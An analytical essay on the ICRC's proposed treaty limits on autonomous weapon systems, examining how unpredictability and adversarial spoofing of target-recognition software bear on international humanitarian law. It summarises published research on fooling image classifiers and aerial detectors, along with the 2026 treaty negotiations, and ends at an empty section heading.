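# Unpredictability and vulnerability to deception in the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons

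## The ICRC, its documents and the rules of war they apply

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that protects and assists victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which governs how wars are fought. The ICRC (2021) wants states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The treaty would ban those that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Part of the worry about unpredictability is that an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises its targets may be able to trick it. It is hard to tell how much this worry contributes to the case for a ban, because the ICRC spread its reasoning over several papers that differ in kind and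 weight.

### An interpreter of the law, not a lawmaker

The ICRC is a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, though it has international legal personality for its humanitarian work. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), its supreme body is an Assembly of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose their own new members and adopt the organisation's doctrine, so states do not vote on its positions.

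States have given the ICRC a role in humanitarian law. Its statutes charge it with working for the "faithful application" of that law and with preparing "any development thereof". The ICRC (2017) has pointed out that the same words appear in the Statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. All states parties to the Geneva Conventions adopted the Movement's statutes, according to Henckaerts (2016) in *Locating the Geneva Conventions Commentaries in the international legal landscape*, so the mandate does not rest on the ICRC's own statutes alone. Henckaerts, who led the ICRC's work on updating its commentaries on the Conventions, also bases its authority on over 150 years of work in wars and on archives that record how states and armed groups have behaved. States adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864 on the ICRC's initiative, according to the organisation's *Our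 mandate and mission*.

The ICRC's mandate covers both applying existing law and preparing new law. Its papers on autonomous weapons do both, sometimes on the same page, so it helps to check whether a given sentence is about existing law or possible new law.

Henckaerts accepts that a commentary cannot amend the law. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp set a stricter limit. In *Non-State Commentaries* (2021), published on the military-law blog Articles of War, they argue that the views of states determine what the law of war contains, and that ICRC commentaries remain opinions "unless and until adopted by States". They rely on the Statute of the International Court of Justice, under which the court applies treaties, custom and general principles, and uses the writings of experts only as a subsidiary aid. Ian Henderson, as director of the Australian military's law centre, proposed a middle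 position, that the commentaries are highly persuasive but not decisive. All of them were discussing the commentaries, which outside authors and reviewers help to write. A position paper states the ICRC's own view, so it probably deserves somewhat less deference.

In practice, the ICRC has more authority than this theory suggests, at least on customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. In 2005 the ICRC published a study listing 161 such rules. Milanovic and Sivakumaran (2022), in *Assessing the authority of the ICRC customary IHL study*, collected citations to it in government statements, court judgments and other influential documents. They found that courts and officials increasingly accept a rule as customary simply because the ICRC study lists it, although some states objected at first and some discontent remains. The study lists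 the ban on indiscriminate weapons as Rule 71. The ICRC therefore has strong authority when it states the ban, but less when it says that a particular kind of autonomous weapon falls under it.

### Five documents, 2019 to 2026

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and since 2015 it has urged states to agree on limits. Much of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon, and in a group of government experts that its member states set up in 2016. The ICRC's reasoning about unpredictability and deception appears in five documents.

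- June 2019: the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) sets out its general view of AI in war, from weapons to cyber operations and advice to commanders, and the ICRC's journal later carried it as a position paper.
- August 2019: the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) is a technical report that combines a round table of independent experts, held in June 2018, with further research and with conclusions that are the ICRC's own; the ICRC also submitted this work to the government experts.
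- June 2020: *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2020), grew out of a workshop in Stockholm and proposes practical measures of human control, as the views of its authors.
- May 2021: the position of 12 May, a short set of recommendations to states with a longer background paper that explains them, is the ICRC's official call for a treaty.
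- October 2025: the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* is a position paper on how existing law applies to these weapons, which the ICRC reissued in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial changes.

Until 2021 the ICRC left open what legal form the limits should take. It said they could be binding rules, policy standards or shared military practices, and the release announcing the 2020 report still referred, in SIPRI's words, to "a new treaty, standards or best practices". The 2019 papers call urgently for limits but not for a treaty ban, which the ICRC demanded only later.

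### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

An autonomous weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radio signal. Its software compares the measurements with a target profile, and the weapon strikes if they match. Because the profile describes a general type of target, such as the radar signature of a class of warship, the person who activates the weapon does not choose the specific target, and may not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

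The ICRC's test for borderline cases is whether a person picks the specific target. A drone that flies itself but fires only at targets its operator has selected is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target someone chose beforehand. Software that only recommends targets to a human also falls outside the definition, although the ICRC has concerns about it too.

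Navies use air-defence guns called close-in weapon systems as a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Once a crew member switches on the autonomous mode, the radar tracks approaching objects, the software compares their speed and direction with the profile of an attacking missile, and the gun fires at any object that fits. The crew member watches and can cancel, but this safeguard is limited when there are only seconds to act. According to the ICRC's August 2019 report, air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them.

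The operator of an anti-radar loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, has less to watch. The operator sends it to an area where enemy radars may be operating, and it circles there, searching for a radio signature programmed into it before launch. When it detects that signature, it flies at the source and explodes. The operator chooses the area and the kind of radar, but which radar the weapon destroys depends on which ones are transmitting at the time.

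Neither weapon needs artificial intelligence. In its 2019 report, the ICRC said that existing autonomous weapons generally used simple, rule-based software to select and attack targets. It also cited a 2017 SIPRI survey that had found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition. Even a landmine crudely meets it, since it goes off when something heavy enough presses on it, without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC pointed to the rapid integration of AI into targeting, but its definition still does not require AI. An argument that depends on machine learning therefore applies to only some of the weapons that the definition covers.

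The ICRC chose a broad definition. It conceded in 2019 that engineers recognise no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems and that neither word has a settled meaning. Its legal analysis treats the two as interchangeable. That makes sense if the legal problem arises because no human chooses the target, since this is true whether the software is simple or sophisticated.

A match triggers the strike, so an enemy has a reason to fake or hide one. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals, or altering what its sensors detect, so that it responds wrongly. For example, a car's satnav that receives counterfeit satellite signals may show the car on a street several miles away, even though the device is not broken.

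### The rules on attacks and weapons

Humanitarian law places its duties on people, such as commanders and operators, so a weapon itself cannot comply with the law or break it. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law, which also binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States.

The first principle, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or because wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to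 military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and military radars usually qualify by their nature, but a hotel qualifies only by its use, for as long as troops are staying in it. This difference matters for any weapon that identifies targets from a profile, because the hotel looks the same whether or not troops are staying there.

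Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The judgement is based on what an attacker could reasonably foresee before the attack, including indirect harm such as the effects on a city of losing its power supply.

The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Attackers must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable, taking military considerations into account, so the duty is not absolute.

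Article 36 of Protocol I requires its member states to review every new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's June 2019 paper calls such reviews a common-sense measure for states outside the Protocol. Reviewers cannot foresee every future attack, so they have to judge the weapon by its normal or expected use. In the ICRC's view, a state that later changes how the weapon functions must review it again.

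Distinction also gives rise to two similar-sounding bans, one of which covers indiscriminate attacks. Under Rule 12 of the customary law study, which the ICRC explains in its *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or if it uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC (2020) gives the example of area bombardment, in which an attacker treats several separate military targets in a town as one large target and shells everything between them. The commander's use of the guns breaks the law even if they are perfectly accurate.

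The other ban, Rule 71, covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that they cannot be directed at a specific military objective or that their effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Biological weapons are the standard example, because a commander can aim one at a barracks but cannot keep the disease from spreading beyond it.

Few governments dispute these definitions in the abstract. States adopted the treaty article behind Rule 12 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions, and the ICRC found no official practice against the definition. But the ICRC admitted that a ban on effects that cannot be limited "as required" by law does not specify those limits. State practice points mainly to effects that escape control in time and space.

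In practice, the bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks differ in who must apply them and when. A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature should fail its legal review, and no commander may use it anywhere. If only a particular attack would be indiscriminate, the weapon remains available, and anyone considering activating it must assess that use. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a target profile for warships, but its sensors sometimes confuse them with ferries. Using it may be lawful on the open ocean, far from civilian shipping, but could make an attack in a crowded strait indiscriminate.

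The line between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon can depend on the wording. In 2021 the ICRC described an indiscriminate weapon as one that, in its normal or expected circumstances of use, cannot be aimed or limited as the law requires. The later legal paper says that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in "all of the normal or expected circumstances". Taken literally, this test is harder to pass. If the navy that bought the ship-hunting weapon expected to use it in crowded straits as well as on the open ocean, its confusion of ferries with targets might make the weapon itself unlawful, and not only the commander's decision to activate it in the wrong place.

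## Unpredictability, unreliability and spoofing in the 2019 papers

Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends partly on how well its user can foresee what it will strike. In its August 2019 report, the ICRC divided that question into parts because people in the debate used "predictable" and "reliable" to mean different things.

### Predictability and reliability

Predictability in the broad sense means knowing what will result from activating the weapon in given circumstances. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing how the weapon carries out its task, and the ICRC treats it as one component of the broad sense. Reliability is how consistently the weapon works as intended, without failures or unintended effects.

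A weapon can have one of these qualities and lack another. The ICRC's simplest example is the anti-personnel landmine. A well-made mine always goes off under enough weight, so it is reliable, and its mechanism is well understood, so it is also predictable in the narrow sense. But the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it or when. It could be an enemy patrol the next morning or a farmer years later. According to the ICRC, this unpredictability led to indiscriminate effects in most of the places where such mines were used, and then to the 1997 treaty that banned them.

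The same is true of the anti-radar loitering weapon, although it is far more sophisticated. Even if it always recognises its programmed signature and never attacks anything else, its operator cannot tell which radar it will destroy or whether civilians will be nearby when it does.

Better engineering would not solve either problem, because the mine and the loitering weapon are both working as designed. Their surroundings trigger them after the user can no longer choose the target. The ICRC therefore says that predictability depends on the environment and the task as well as the design, and that users can increase it by limiting where, for how long and against what the weapon operates. In its view, some unpredictability will always remain. Broad unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree, which makes it hard to decide which weapons would fall under a ban on "unpredictable" weapons like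 the one the ICRC proposed in 2021.

### What machine learning adds

In a rule-based weapon, such as a warship's air-defence gun, programmers write the conditions for firing, and anyone with access to the code can check them. With machine learning, developers instead supply data, such as thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, and a training process adjusts the software until its outputs fit the data, without anyone writing down the resulting rule. In its June 2019 paper, the ICRC warned that developers may find it hard to tell when training is complete, or even what the system has learned.

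Most image-recognition software also gives no reasons for its answers and does too many calculations for a person to follow. The ICRC's August report gives the example of software trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or label an empty chair as a cat. A human would not make these mistakes, so a human tester may not think to look for them.

Some systems keep learning after deployment. Most civilian developers stop training a system before release, because training it during use leads to more errors. If a weapon kept learning in the field, the version in use would no longer be the one that passed its tests. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that a state must review a weapon again after changing how it functions, because the weapon's functioning would change without anyone deciding to change it.

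All of this is unpredictability in the narrow sense, and it adds to the broad unpredictability that the landmine already has. In 2019 the ICRC doubted that machine learning could ever lawfully control the selection and attack of targets, though it was mostly talking about future weapons.

### Where spoofing enters

In the June paper, the ICRC first lists unpredictability, opacity, bias and the software's lack of any understanding of what it sees. It then adds that AI will be even harder to trust where one can assume that adversaries will use countermeasures, such as trying to spoof each other's systems. The earlier reasons for distrust do not depend on spoofing.

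In August the ICRC made a stronger claim, that vulnerability to spoofing "amplifies the core problems of predictability and reliability". It included this sentence in the summary it gave the government experts but explained it only in the full report, mainly in the discussion of testing.

The argument starts from the premise that tests can estimate how a system will perform but cannot guarantee it. Testers cannot try every input that a weapon might meet, or even tell what share of its possible outputs they have covered. Simulations allow more trials, but their builders must already know which situations are critical and how to recreate them. Developers of self-driving cars may need millions or billions of kilometres of driving to catch rare situations, and they will still miss some.

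Even a good estimate assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Adversarial conditions, the ICRC's term for changes to the environment designed to trick or spoof a system, undermine that assumption. An enemy who finds a rare failure and reproduces it on purpose makes it more frequent. Most people on a city street are not trying to fool self-driving cars, but the ICRC argues that a user in war could assume the enemy is constantly trying to fool the system. It called the problem "exponentially worse" in armed conflict, using the phrase figuratively.

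The ICRC acknowledged that spoofing has limits. A deceptive pattern has to keep working when the object turns or the camera zooms, and a pattern that tricks one algorithm may not trick another. The ICRC also accepted that a person checking a live video feed could guard against spoofing to some extent.

### The turtle and the stop sign

The ICRC relied on two experiments with physical objects. In the better known one, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tried to fix a weakness of earlier deceptive images, which tended to stop working when the camera moved. Their program rendered an object from many random angles and distances and in different lighting. It then adjusted the object's surface colours to raise the average probability of a chosen wrong label across these views, while penalising visible changes.

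The researchers had full access to the image classifier they were attacking. They chose the wrong labels at random, "rifle" for a turtle and "espresso" for a baseball, then 3D-printed altered versions of both objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and was right in 2%. The corresponding figures for the baseball were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

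Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier covered 17 American road signs and was 91% accurate in ordinary tests. It labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 positions they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away. When they filmed the sign with a phone from a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

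The ICRC overstated this result by describing it as tricking the image recognition systems "used in self-driving cars". Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves, and they cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped more or less at random, the share of pictures given the attack's intended label fell to about 70%. A car or a weapon must also first find an object within a wider scene, using software called a detector. The experiment did not test detectors. Another 2017 paper reported its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, though Eykholt and colleagues noted that they had since extended their method to one detector. So in 2019 the ICRC had good evidence that a physical object can fool an image classifier, but little evidence about any system resembling a weapon.

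### Newer tests from the air

More recent work is closer to the military case because it tests detectors that view vehicles from above. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patches, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the roofs of three cars. They used 7,351 frames of footage, filmed from about 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The patches cut an older detector's confidence that it was seeing a car to between 20% and 34% of the normal level in the street, and to between 21% and 75% in the car park. Patches on the ground around the car had worked best in digital tests but did worse than roof patches outdoors, so the digital results were a poor guide to which attack would succeed.

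Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a much smaller effect. They tested how much of an attack's success comes from the pattern and how much from having any object on the roof. In simulated aerial images, a control decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the success against four detectors, and the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. They found no effect in a physical trial with printed decals, but the trial was too small to rule out the success rate of about 12% seen in simulation.

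Shrestha and colleagues had more success against software that labels an image pixel by pixel, but only at close range. From nearly overhead, the attack worked in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Patterns made for a single image worked every time in a sample of 24. It was harder to make one pattern that worked on every vehicle from every height and angle, which an enemy would normally need.

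Defences have improved too. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a detector on pictures in which they had blacked out the background and put random patches on the cars. When they attached printed attack patches to real car roofs, the average confidence was 0.01 for the undefended detector, 0.38 after ordinary additional training and 0.75 with their defence. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50. In digital tests, attackers who knew the defence lowered the confidence to 0.62, and their best variation lowered it to 0.48. Similarly, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a broader comparison of 11 defences and 13 attacks, attacks adapted to a defence could "substantially bypass" it. These results support the ICRC's point about testing better than the turtle does, because they show that a defence's test score is no longer reliable once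 attackers adapt to it.

The explicitly military evidence is more limited. *VFACamou* (2026) is a method for designing clothing that hides people from detectors on drones. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of detector, a lower rate than in simulation. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) works digitally on radar images and leaves physical feasibility to future work. A different radar paper called *ARMOR* (2026) describes training on attacked examples as particularly effective, but notes that it often requires a larger network and so more computation.

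Since 2019, researchers have shown that physical patterns can defeat some detectors from the air, but the effect ranges from large to undetectable depending on the software, the height and the angle. The aerial field tests measured whether a pattern could hide a vehicle, but not whether it could make a harmless vehicle look like a target.

### When the forecast depends on the enemy

An invented example shows how that second kind of deception would affect a forecast. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles to its target profile in tests. If 200 civilian vehicles pass through the area where it is active, its user should expect 2 false triggers.

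Now suppose the enemy has found a pattern that produces a match 80% of the time and puts it on 100 of those vehicles, perhaps to use up the attacker's munitions or to cause an outcry. The marked vehicles should produce 80 false triggers and the other 100 should produce 1, which makes 81. For any number *n* of marked vehicles, the expected total is

0.80*n* + 0.01(200 − *n*) = 2 + 0.79*n*,

so it could be anything from 2 to 160.

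The weapon still wrongly matches 1% of unmarked vehicles, as it did in the test. If the testers knew about the pattern, they could also measure the 80% in new trials. But they could not measure *n*, because the enemy chooses it, possibly after learning how the weapon works. The user's forecast now depends on a guess about the enemy's behaviour, and the ICRC later made such guesses part of its argument about the user's legal duties.

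Given the field results, the enemy's pattern would probably work less than 80% of the time. But the weapon's ordinary error rate is so low that even a poor pattern would matter. If the pattern worked only 5% of the time, marking 100 vehicles would still triple the expected number of false triggers, from 2 to 6.

### Missing, striking the wrong thing, and hacking

Much real deception would have a different purpose from the one in the example. Patterned clothing and roof patches are meant to protect the enemy's own people and vehicles by making a weapon miss them. The danger to civilians is indirect, because a weapon that does not recognise the tank below it may fly on and mistake something elsewhere for a target.

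Deception that makes a weapon strike the wrong thing can directly endanger civilians, depending on what it strikes and who is nearby. A strike on a dummy tank in an empty field wastes a missile but hurts nobody, whereas a strike on the same dummy beside a clinic endangers the patients. A pattern that makes the weapon mistake a civilian car for a target exposes the passengers to attack.

An attacker who hacks a weapon's software or communications can redirect it without changing anything its sensors detect. This could be the most dangerous possibility. However, the ICRC uses the term "adversarial conditions" for changes to the environment, so it doesn't cover hacking. Hackers could also take over a remotely piloted drone, so hacking is a weak argument against autonomy in particular.

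The ICRC's 2019 papers do not separate deception that hides a target from deception that causes a mistaken strike. The August report distinguishes false positives from false negatives in discussing ordinary errors, but not in discussing spoofing. The distinction matters because the recent aerial evidence is mostly about hiding, the form of deception that endangers civilians least. The turtle and stop sign experiments are closer to a mistaken strike, but they tested classifiers on photographs.

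### Is spoofing really a problem of predictability?

A sceptic could reply that a spoofable weapon may be highly predictable, at least to the person spoofing it. Athalye and colleagues chose the label "rifle" before they printed the turtle, and the classifier usually gave that label. On this view, the weapon is unreliable rather than unpredictable, and engineers should treat spoofing like any other fault.

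The sceptic is right that reliability suffers, because the ICRC's full definition of reliability rules out unintended effects, such as a strike on a marked civilian car. The point about the attacker also weakens the link with narrow predictability. Someone who can steer a system's output must know something useful about how it responds, and a user with the same access could run the same search for patterns. But the user would still not know how many other patterns remained undiscovered.

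Broad predictability is different because it depends on whether the user can foresee the outcome, and the enemy's knowledge doesn't help the user do that. The ICRC defines this sense in terms of given circumstances, but it must count the user's ignorance of those circumstances as part of the problem, because it calls the loitering weapon highly unpredictable. The sceptic might argue that if the circumstances include 100 marked vehicles, the expected result is 81 and is therefore predictable. The same reasoning would make the loitering weapon predictable once the circumstances included a list of the radars then transmitting, which contradicts the ICRC's description of it.

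Decoys also work against simple weapons. If an enemy leaves a transmitter with the right signature in a field, the anti-radar weapon will dive on it. The weapon is still predictable in the narrow sense, because it does exactly what everyone knows it does, but it is not predictable in the broad sense, because the user does not know where the enemy has put transmitters. The ICRC's August summary attributes the vulnerability to AI and machine learning, but if predictability is meant in the broad sense, the argument applies to any weapon that fires when its sensors find a match.

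Machine learning probably makes the problem worse. The user of an anti-radar weapon can say what would attract it: anything that transmits the signature. Nobody can write a similar list for a neural network that labels a turtle as a rifle, and a person looking at the altered object may notice nothing odd. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, designed their stickers to pass for graffiti. Users who do not know how the software recognises a target cannot tell which tricks to expect. This is the most plausible reading of the ICRC's claim that spoofing "amplifies" unpredictability.

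## The 2021 proposal: banning unpredictable weapons and restricting the rest

By May 2021 the ICRC had decided that standards and shared practices would not be enough. In its position of 12 May, it asked states to adopt new binding rules, consisting of two bans and a set of restrictions.

The first ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The second would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. States would regulate the remaining weapons through a combination of four kinds of limit:

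- on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military objectives by nature;
- on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, partly so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- on the situations of use, such as allowing only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on how people and the weapon interact, so that someone can supervise it effectively, intervene in time and switch it off.

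The words "such as" present these limits as examples, so a treaty could permit more kinds of target, or some civilian presence, and still follow the recommendation.

### The argument for the first ban

The ICRC starts from the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Users need to know roughly what will set a weapon off in order to direct it at a military objective or keep its effects within legal limits. The ICRC argues that if they cannot reasonably anticipate this, they cannot control the weapon's effects as the law requires. This would be the case with some autonomous weapons, notably those with opaque software and those that change their targeting parameters during use. The ICRC concludes that existing law prohibits such weapons and that a treaty should expressly ban them.

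Not knowing what will trigger a weapon may not mean lacking control over it, because users can sometimes limit its effects anyway. Suppose a navy builds an opaque ship-hunting weapon and plans to use it only in a stretch of ocean closed to civilian ships. Nobody can say exactly which features of a ship will trigger it, but it can't hit an unlawful target there, so it is probably not indiscriminate in its expected use. The words "designed or used" allow the proposed ban to cover its use in a busy strait too, but the rule against indiscriminate attacks is the existing rule that best supports this part of the ban.

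The ICRC also holds that legal reviewers could not reasonably determine whether an opaque weapon is lawful. This does not prove that the weapon is unlawful, but Article 36 requires member states to make the determination, so a state that cannot make it has a good reason not to deploy the weapon.

The word "explained" adds a requirement beyond the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC wants users to be able to explain why a weapon struck a particular person or object, so that courts can hold people to account for violations. A weapon could conceivably hit only military targets even though its users can't explain why it hit those targets. Here the ICRC seems to be developing the law and not just restating it.

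### What the ICRC said about interference

The ICRC does not mention spoofing in the 2021 position or the background paper. It mentions other interference twice, both times when discussing remote-controlled weapons. An enemy can jam, cut or hack the link between an operator and an armed drone, so proponents of autonomous weapons see the ability to fight without a link as an advantage. The ICRC also warns that many remote-controlled weapons can already identify and track targets by themselves, so a hacker, a malfunction, a software upgrade or a change of military doctrine could turn one into an autonomous weapon.

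Footnotes connect the first ban to spoofing. One lists the August 2019 report among the studies behind the position. Another cites both 2019 papers, which discuss spoofing, to support the claim that machine learning makes it extremely difficult to understand, predict and explain how a weapon works, "irrespective of its environment of use". That claim is about opacity, whereas spoofing works by changing the environment.

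The ICRC may still have been concerned about deception, since the position is short and the ICRC presents it as the product of its earlier work. But its 2021 argument for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons would hold even if no enemy ever tried to trick one.

### The ban on targeting people

The ICRC's first ground for the second ban is ethical, and this ban does not rest on spoofing either. A weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile cannot deliberate, bear moral responsibility or hold back from a killing the law would allow, as a person can. The ICRC calls the result "death by algorithm".

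The ICRC's legal objection to anti-personnel autonomous weapons is that a person's status is hard to judge. Civilians can take part in hostilities, and soldiers can surrender or react to wounds, in such different ways that the ICRC doubts a target profile could separate lawful targets from protected people. A person's status can also change quickly. A soldier who is a lawful target when the weapon is launched may have surrendered by the time it arrives. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, though it does not call lawful use impossible. It cites the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. In 2021 it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use other than such mines.

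This ban would apply even to an autonomous weapon that nobody could spoof. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) clarifies the scope with proposed treaty wording, which would prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would apparently remain outside the ban, even though it might kill the crew.

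### How the four limits reduce the room for deception

The ICRC based the four limits on how armed forces already use autonomous weapons. It defends them mainly by arguing that circumstances may change between launch and strike, and does not present them as protection against spoofing. Each limit would probably also make deception harder or less harmful, though this is an inference.

The ICRC favours limiting the types of target to objects such as missiles, military radars and warships because their legal status is relatively stable. Under this limit, an enemy who wanted a weapon to hit a family car would have to make the car look like a missile or a warship to the weapon's sensors, which is harder than making it look like a military jeep. The limit helps more when the target's signature is harder to fake. Few civilian objects can match the speed of an incoming missile, but a simple transmitter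 can imitate a military radar.

**Duration, area and scale.** The hypothetical weapon that an enemy could trick by marking vehicles had an expected 2 to 160 false triggers in an area with 200 civilian vehicles. If a smaller area and a shorter mission reduce the traffic to 20 vehicles, the range falls to between 0.2 and 16. A cap of three strikes is a stronger limit, because the weapon then cannot attack more than three wrong vehicles whatever the enemy does. This gives the user a worst case to plan around, though it does not make individual strikes more accurate. A short mission also leaves the enemy less time to set up decoys, unless the enemy has already studied the same model of weapon.

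Restricting autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present probably protects civilians best, because it works even when an enemy deceives the weapon. The ICRC's examples include the high seas far from shipping lanes and a fenced-off military compound. An enemy could still try to bring civilians into the area, or send a mobile weapon fake satellite signals so that it strays outside.

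**Supervision and deactivation.** In August 2019 the ICRC accepted that human verification may guard against spoofing "to a certain extent". A person watching a video feed would see that the 3D-printed turtle was not a rifle. The same person would be less help if the screen showed only the software's label, or if they had only seconds to decide. Supervision also requires a communications link, which the enemy can jam. Designers could make the weapon stop attacking when it loses contact, but it could then no longer fight without a link, which is one of the reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons.

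### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

If humanitarian law already prohibits the worst of these weapons, as the ICRC's argument implies, states may see little need to prohibit them again. Russia made a similar argument in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. Its delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI, that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war.

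In 2021 the ICRC replied that existing rules do not answer every question, and that new ones would specify how the law applies, give states legal certainty and address ethical concerns that go beyond the law. Without new rules, it feared, military practice might weaken the protections civilians now have. This is a good argument for the second ban, because current law does not generally prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but it supports the first ban only if the new wording is clearer than the old.

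The ICRC also rejects the comparison between humans and machines that often accompanies claims about reduced harm. It would instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using weapons whose specific targets they choose. This is fairer because people are responsible in both cases. But the ICRC also asserts, without offering measurements, that autonomous weapons weaken precision and accuracy. A weapon may hit its target more accurately even if its user knows less about what that target will be.

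### How much predictability is sufficient?

All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, so the ban has to be limited to those that are not "sufficiently" predictable, but the ICRC does not say how predictable a weapon must be. Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, foresaw in May 2021 that this would cause a dispute.

The dispute reached the Geneva expert group during its final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), delegates discussed a clause requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An earlier draft had said "adequately" predictable and reliable. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the clause set. It joined Australia and France in asking to restore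 a qualifier, either "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom also proposed "sufficiently" and pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

The ban on unpredictable weapons might rule out every autonomous weapon if it had no qualifier, since none is perfectly predictable, but a qualifier lets states disagree about which weapons are banned. The ICRC's background paper offers a partial test, which is whether the people responsible could reasonably anticipate what would trigger a strike. The ICRC also said in 2021 that it wanted to work out with states exactly what the bans would cover.

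Humanitarian law already contains other vague standards, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" civilian harm, so vagueness alone is not a reason to reject the ban. But those standards mostly guide commanders' decisions about particular attacks. A ban on a kind of weapon needs to be more precise, because a state has to know whether the weapon is legal before it spends years developing it.

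Deception makes it harder to tell which weapons the ICRC's 2021 proposal would ban as unpredictable, because the wording leaves unclear whether users can "sufficiently" predict effects that depend partly on the enemy's choices.

### Can testing make up for opacity?

An opaque process can still have well-tested outcomes. Engineers might be unable to explain how a neural network recognises warships, yet find that it has never selected anything else in thousands of realistic trials. Its users would then have good grounds to expect the same result in similar conditions. The ICRC's proposed ban refers to a weapon's effects, not its inner workings, so it might not prohibit such a weapon for being unpredictable.

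The ICRC replied in 2021 that nobody could reasonably determine whether an opaque weapon is lawful. This seems hasty, because test results are evidence about a weapon's effects even when its software is opaque. The ICRC gave a better answer to the testing objection in 2019, probably its best, when it argued that an enemy trying to spoof a weapon will look for conditions the tests did not cover. The 2021 text leaves this argument out.

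Delegates argued over testing in 2026 as well. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom asked whether simulations were necessary in every case.

### What the Geneva drafts kept

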